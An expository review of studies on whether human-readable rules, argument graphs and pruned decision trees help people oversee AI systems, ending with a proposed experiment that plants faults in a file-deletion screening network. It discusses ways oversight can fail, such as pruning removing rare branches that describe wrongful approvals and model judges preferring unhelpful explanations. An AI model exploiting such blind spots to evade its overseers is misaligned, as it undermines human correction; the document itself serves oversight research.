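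Users may also be unable to judge the scores, since few people could say whether an argument deserves 0.6 or 0.8. With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument is stronger, so users don't need to judge exact scores. An interface could also show the score at which the verdict would flip, which is 0.6 for the supporter in the file example. Judging the scores gets harder as graphs grow. ArgLLM-App limits graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a full graph has 73 boxes, including the claim.

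People who can change scores can also do so to get the answer they want. An employee who wants a file deleted could lower the score of every argument for keeping it. A company would have to decide who may change which scores, and record each change.

These replies remain largely untested on users. Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation to future work in both 2024 and 2026, as did Dejl and colleagues for ArgEval. Vasileiou and colleagues list as open questions whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in such graphs, and whether checking a graph takes longer than making the decision alone. A useful experiment would be to plant false arguments in some of the graphs, then count how many false arguments users find and how many sound ones they weaken by mistake.

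## Do people catch more errors when they are given rules?

Rules and argument graphs help with oversight only if the people who read them notice what is wrong with the system behind them. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, separated readable output from useful output by defining three grades of learning program:

- A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
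- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) meets the second standard by design, but only an experiment with people can show that a system meets the third. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore argues that we should judge how comprehensible a hypothesis is by whether people can use it correctly.

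Asking people for their opinion is easier than testing them. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations and answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?" Nine said yes without reservation for each explanation. This does not show that they could predict the agent's next action. Veronese and colleagues, who learned rules for warehouse robots, prefer measures that involve no users because they consider user studies subjective and inconsistent between groups. That criticism is fair for opinion surveys, but much less so for tests with right and wrong answers.

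### A relation that students could apply but not discover

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the comprehensibility of a set of rules as people's average accuracy on new cases after they study the rules briefly. It borrows this method from school reading tests.

The test of Michie's third grade used the relation "grandparent", disguised as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry. The 43 participants were undergraduates who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. One group of 22 first tried to work out the relation from examples. Only one of them found the correct rules, and that student is excluded from the scores below. Both groups then saw the rules that an ILP system had learned.

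| Students | What they had seen | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First group (21) | Examples only | 1.76 |
| First group (21) | Examples, then the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group (21) | The rules, with no attempt of their own first | 4.33 |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, because neither group had practised. Students averaged 1.76 without the rules and 4.33 with them, a large difference of slightly more than one standard deviation. Part of this difference may reflect confidence. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held for a given pair, so guessing would score 2.5 on average on those alone. The average of 1.76 suggests that many students without the rules gave no answer or chose "don't know".

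The experiment shows that people can apply a correct rule they could not have found themselves. Predicting a network's answers from a surrogate rule is harder, because the rule may be wrong too. Suppose a person applies a rule correctly 75% of the time, which is about what the first group achieved. Suppose also that the rule matches a network's yes-or-no answers on 90% of inputs. If the two errors are independent, the person predicts the network correctly 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

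### Fewer rules are not always easier

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students with similar training about four family relations. Half of each student's problems used an extra predicate meaning "parent", which shortens some definitions. The average scores here combine the study's figures for students who named the relation correctly, named it incorrectly or gave no name.

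| Relation | Rules without "parent" | Rules with "parent" | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

Students did best on the relation with the longest definition and worst on "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself. All students saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have helped with the longest definition, which came third, and tiredness may have hurt on "ancestor", which came fourth. Even so, counting rules is a poor way to predict what people will understand. The extra predicate helped only in the hardest version of the great-grandparent problem, where the predicates had meaningless names, and even there the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

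The study also accidentally shows how easily readers miss errors. Experts studying how people read rules missed a mistake in a rule with only two conditions. As printed, the version of "grandfather" with the extra predicate says that X is a parent of Y's father, which includes a paternal grandmother and excludes a maternal grandfather. If students saw this version, it would help explain why so few of them named the relation correctly.

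### When rules made people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to claim territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online whose first test scores were close to average. All practised on examples and learned which moves were correct. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, that the researchers had produced from learned rules. Everyone then took a second test without explanations.

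| Positions in the test | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse than practice alone (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns length. They model a learner as someone searching through all the rule sets of a given size, whose number is

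m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, p the number of predicates and j the maximum number of conditions in a rule. The game has four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions. Two rules then allow 1,024 possibilities, four allow about a million, and the seven rules of the three-move strategy allow about 34 billion. Beyond some limit, people learn only part of the strategy and play worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

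The other limit is mental effort. A rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate this effort by adding up the symbols a person must handle while applying the rules. The rule for winning in one move amounts to looking for the winning move, which players would do anyway. The rule for winning in two moves offers a shortcut, which is to choose a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none.

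This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Ai and colleagues estimated the length limit from what people in the same experiment wrote about the three-move strategy, rather than setting it in advance and checking it on a new task. Their estimate was two rules for the online participants and four for a small group of students. The harm may also depend on memory, since players could not look at the explanations during the final test, whereas an overseer can usually keep the rules on the screen.

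### Later attempts to teach with rules

Later experiments had mixed results. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to merge two ordered rows of fruit and to sort a row by weight. They recruited 124 people online and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Explanations based on learned rules had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, but people who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001).

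In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), participants looked for faults in electrical circuits rather than in a model. They had to choose the test that would best narrow down which gate was broken. If any of eight gates could be at fault, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54. An ILP system learned a strategy for choosing tests. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from the learned programs, and 42 read short explanations by experts.

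Neither the experts' explanations nor the language models' had a significant overall effect, on circuits or on two related problems. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone (d = 1.08), and the language models' explanations did not. This was one of several subgroups the researchers examined afterwards, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.046), so it needs to be replicated.

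Language models acting as judges had rated the automatic explanations above the handwritten templates of earlier studies, partly because they gave higher ratings to depth and detail. An overseer who has one model explain a set of rules and another grade the explanation could therefore choose a text that helps nobody. The models in this trial date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better explanations, but high grades alone would not prove it.

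*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compared ways of simplifying an explanation. Participants saw two explained examples of a kind of flower, mushroom or cactus, then classified six new ones without help. Grouping details, such as by writing "water or mud" instead of the particular habitat, made people more accurate. Removing details that did not affect the answer made them faster.

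Both results need care when applied to oversight. "Water or mud" is simpler, but the reader also learns from it that mud counts, which isn't clear from an explanation that mentions only water. This extra information may account for some of the gain in accuracy. Removing conditions is riskier. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. Every flower in the set has spiky leaves, so the method drops that condition. The shorter rule is right about those flowers but wrong about one with smooth leaves.

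Changing the layout avoids this risk because it can leave the content unchanged. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and others in which people answered questions faster and more accurately with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others, people were three times as accurate at describing a class from independent rules as from an ordered list, where each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does.

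### Pruning a tree until people can read it

The decision trees extracted from networks can be far larger than anything in these experiments. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. A person can still follow a single decision in a tree that size, because a decision in a balanced tree takes five tests if there are 32 leaves and only ten if there are 1,024. But to find out what the tree never does, or does only in odd cases, a person has to read every path.

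Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrink such trees step by step. They start with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves that imitates a trained network. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. It runs the tree and counts how often each node comes into use.
2. It removes a batch of the least-used nodes and merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action.
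3. It runs the smaller tree and measures the average reward.
4. It keeps the change if the reward passes an acceptance test. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

The acceptance test requires a reward of at least

min( max( previous reward − allowed loss, floor ), ceiling )

Suppose the original tree has a reward of 200, the allowed loss per step is 10, and the required reward has a floor of 160 and a ceiling of 190. The first smaller tree must have a reward of at least 190. If its reward is exactly 190, the requirement for the next tree is 180, and so on down to 160. If pruning raises the reward to 230, the requirement for the next tree is still only 190.

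The results for landing a simulated spacecraft show how uneven the process can be:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |

The 32-leaf tree is 97% smaller than the original and keeps 87% of its reward. But rewards varied widely around these averages, by 91 points for the smallest tree in the table and 158 for the one with 121 leaves. Chance may therefore explain part of the drop and recovery. On harder tasks, much of the loss came before any pruning. For a simulated walking robot, the unpruned tree earned less than half of the network's reward.

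The main problem for oversight is that the method, like TREPAN, neglects branches that few inputs reach, so a rare branch that describes wrongful approvals would be among the first candidates for removal. If the reward ignores who owns a file, the acceptance test would allow that removal. An overseer who wants a description of the network should test for agreement with the network instead of reward, and protect every branch that leads to a forbidden action.

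Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better. They counted leaves instead, and they say controlled user studies are still necessary. Students' trouble with "ancestor" is a good reason to run them.

### An experiment with planted faults

None of these experiments asked people to find a planted fault in a neural network or to predict where one would fail. The closest result comes from software engineering. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners read requirements that a program had derived from regulations. The rate at which they identified concerns, such as ambiguities and edge cases, rose from 40.0% to 59.2% after they saw plain-language explanations. Taking a second look at the requirements may account for some of the increase. An overseer would also want to know how many of the extra concerns were justified.

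Experimenters could test this directly by taking several versions of the network that screens deletion requests and planting a fault in some of them, such as allowing any deletion if the request mentions an office move. The fault should not break any written requirement, because a program can search rules for those violations, and people reading the rules are most useful for noticing behaviour that nobody thought to forbid.

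All participants would have the same amount of time and could send their own requests to the network. One group would get no rules, a second would get a full set of extracted rules that includes the fault, and a third would get a shortened set that leaves it out. The rules would stay on the screen. The third group matters most, because if it finds fewer faults than the group without rules, the shortened rules have made oversight worse. Participants would also predict the network's answers to new requests, some of them close to the fault.

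Such an experiment needs more people than most of the experiments above. If 40% find the fault without rules and 60% find it with them, each group needs about 97 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The largest group in the circuit experiment had 62 people. Some of the networks should have no planted fault, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by reporting every rule as suspicious.
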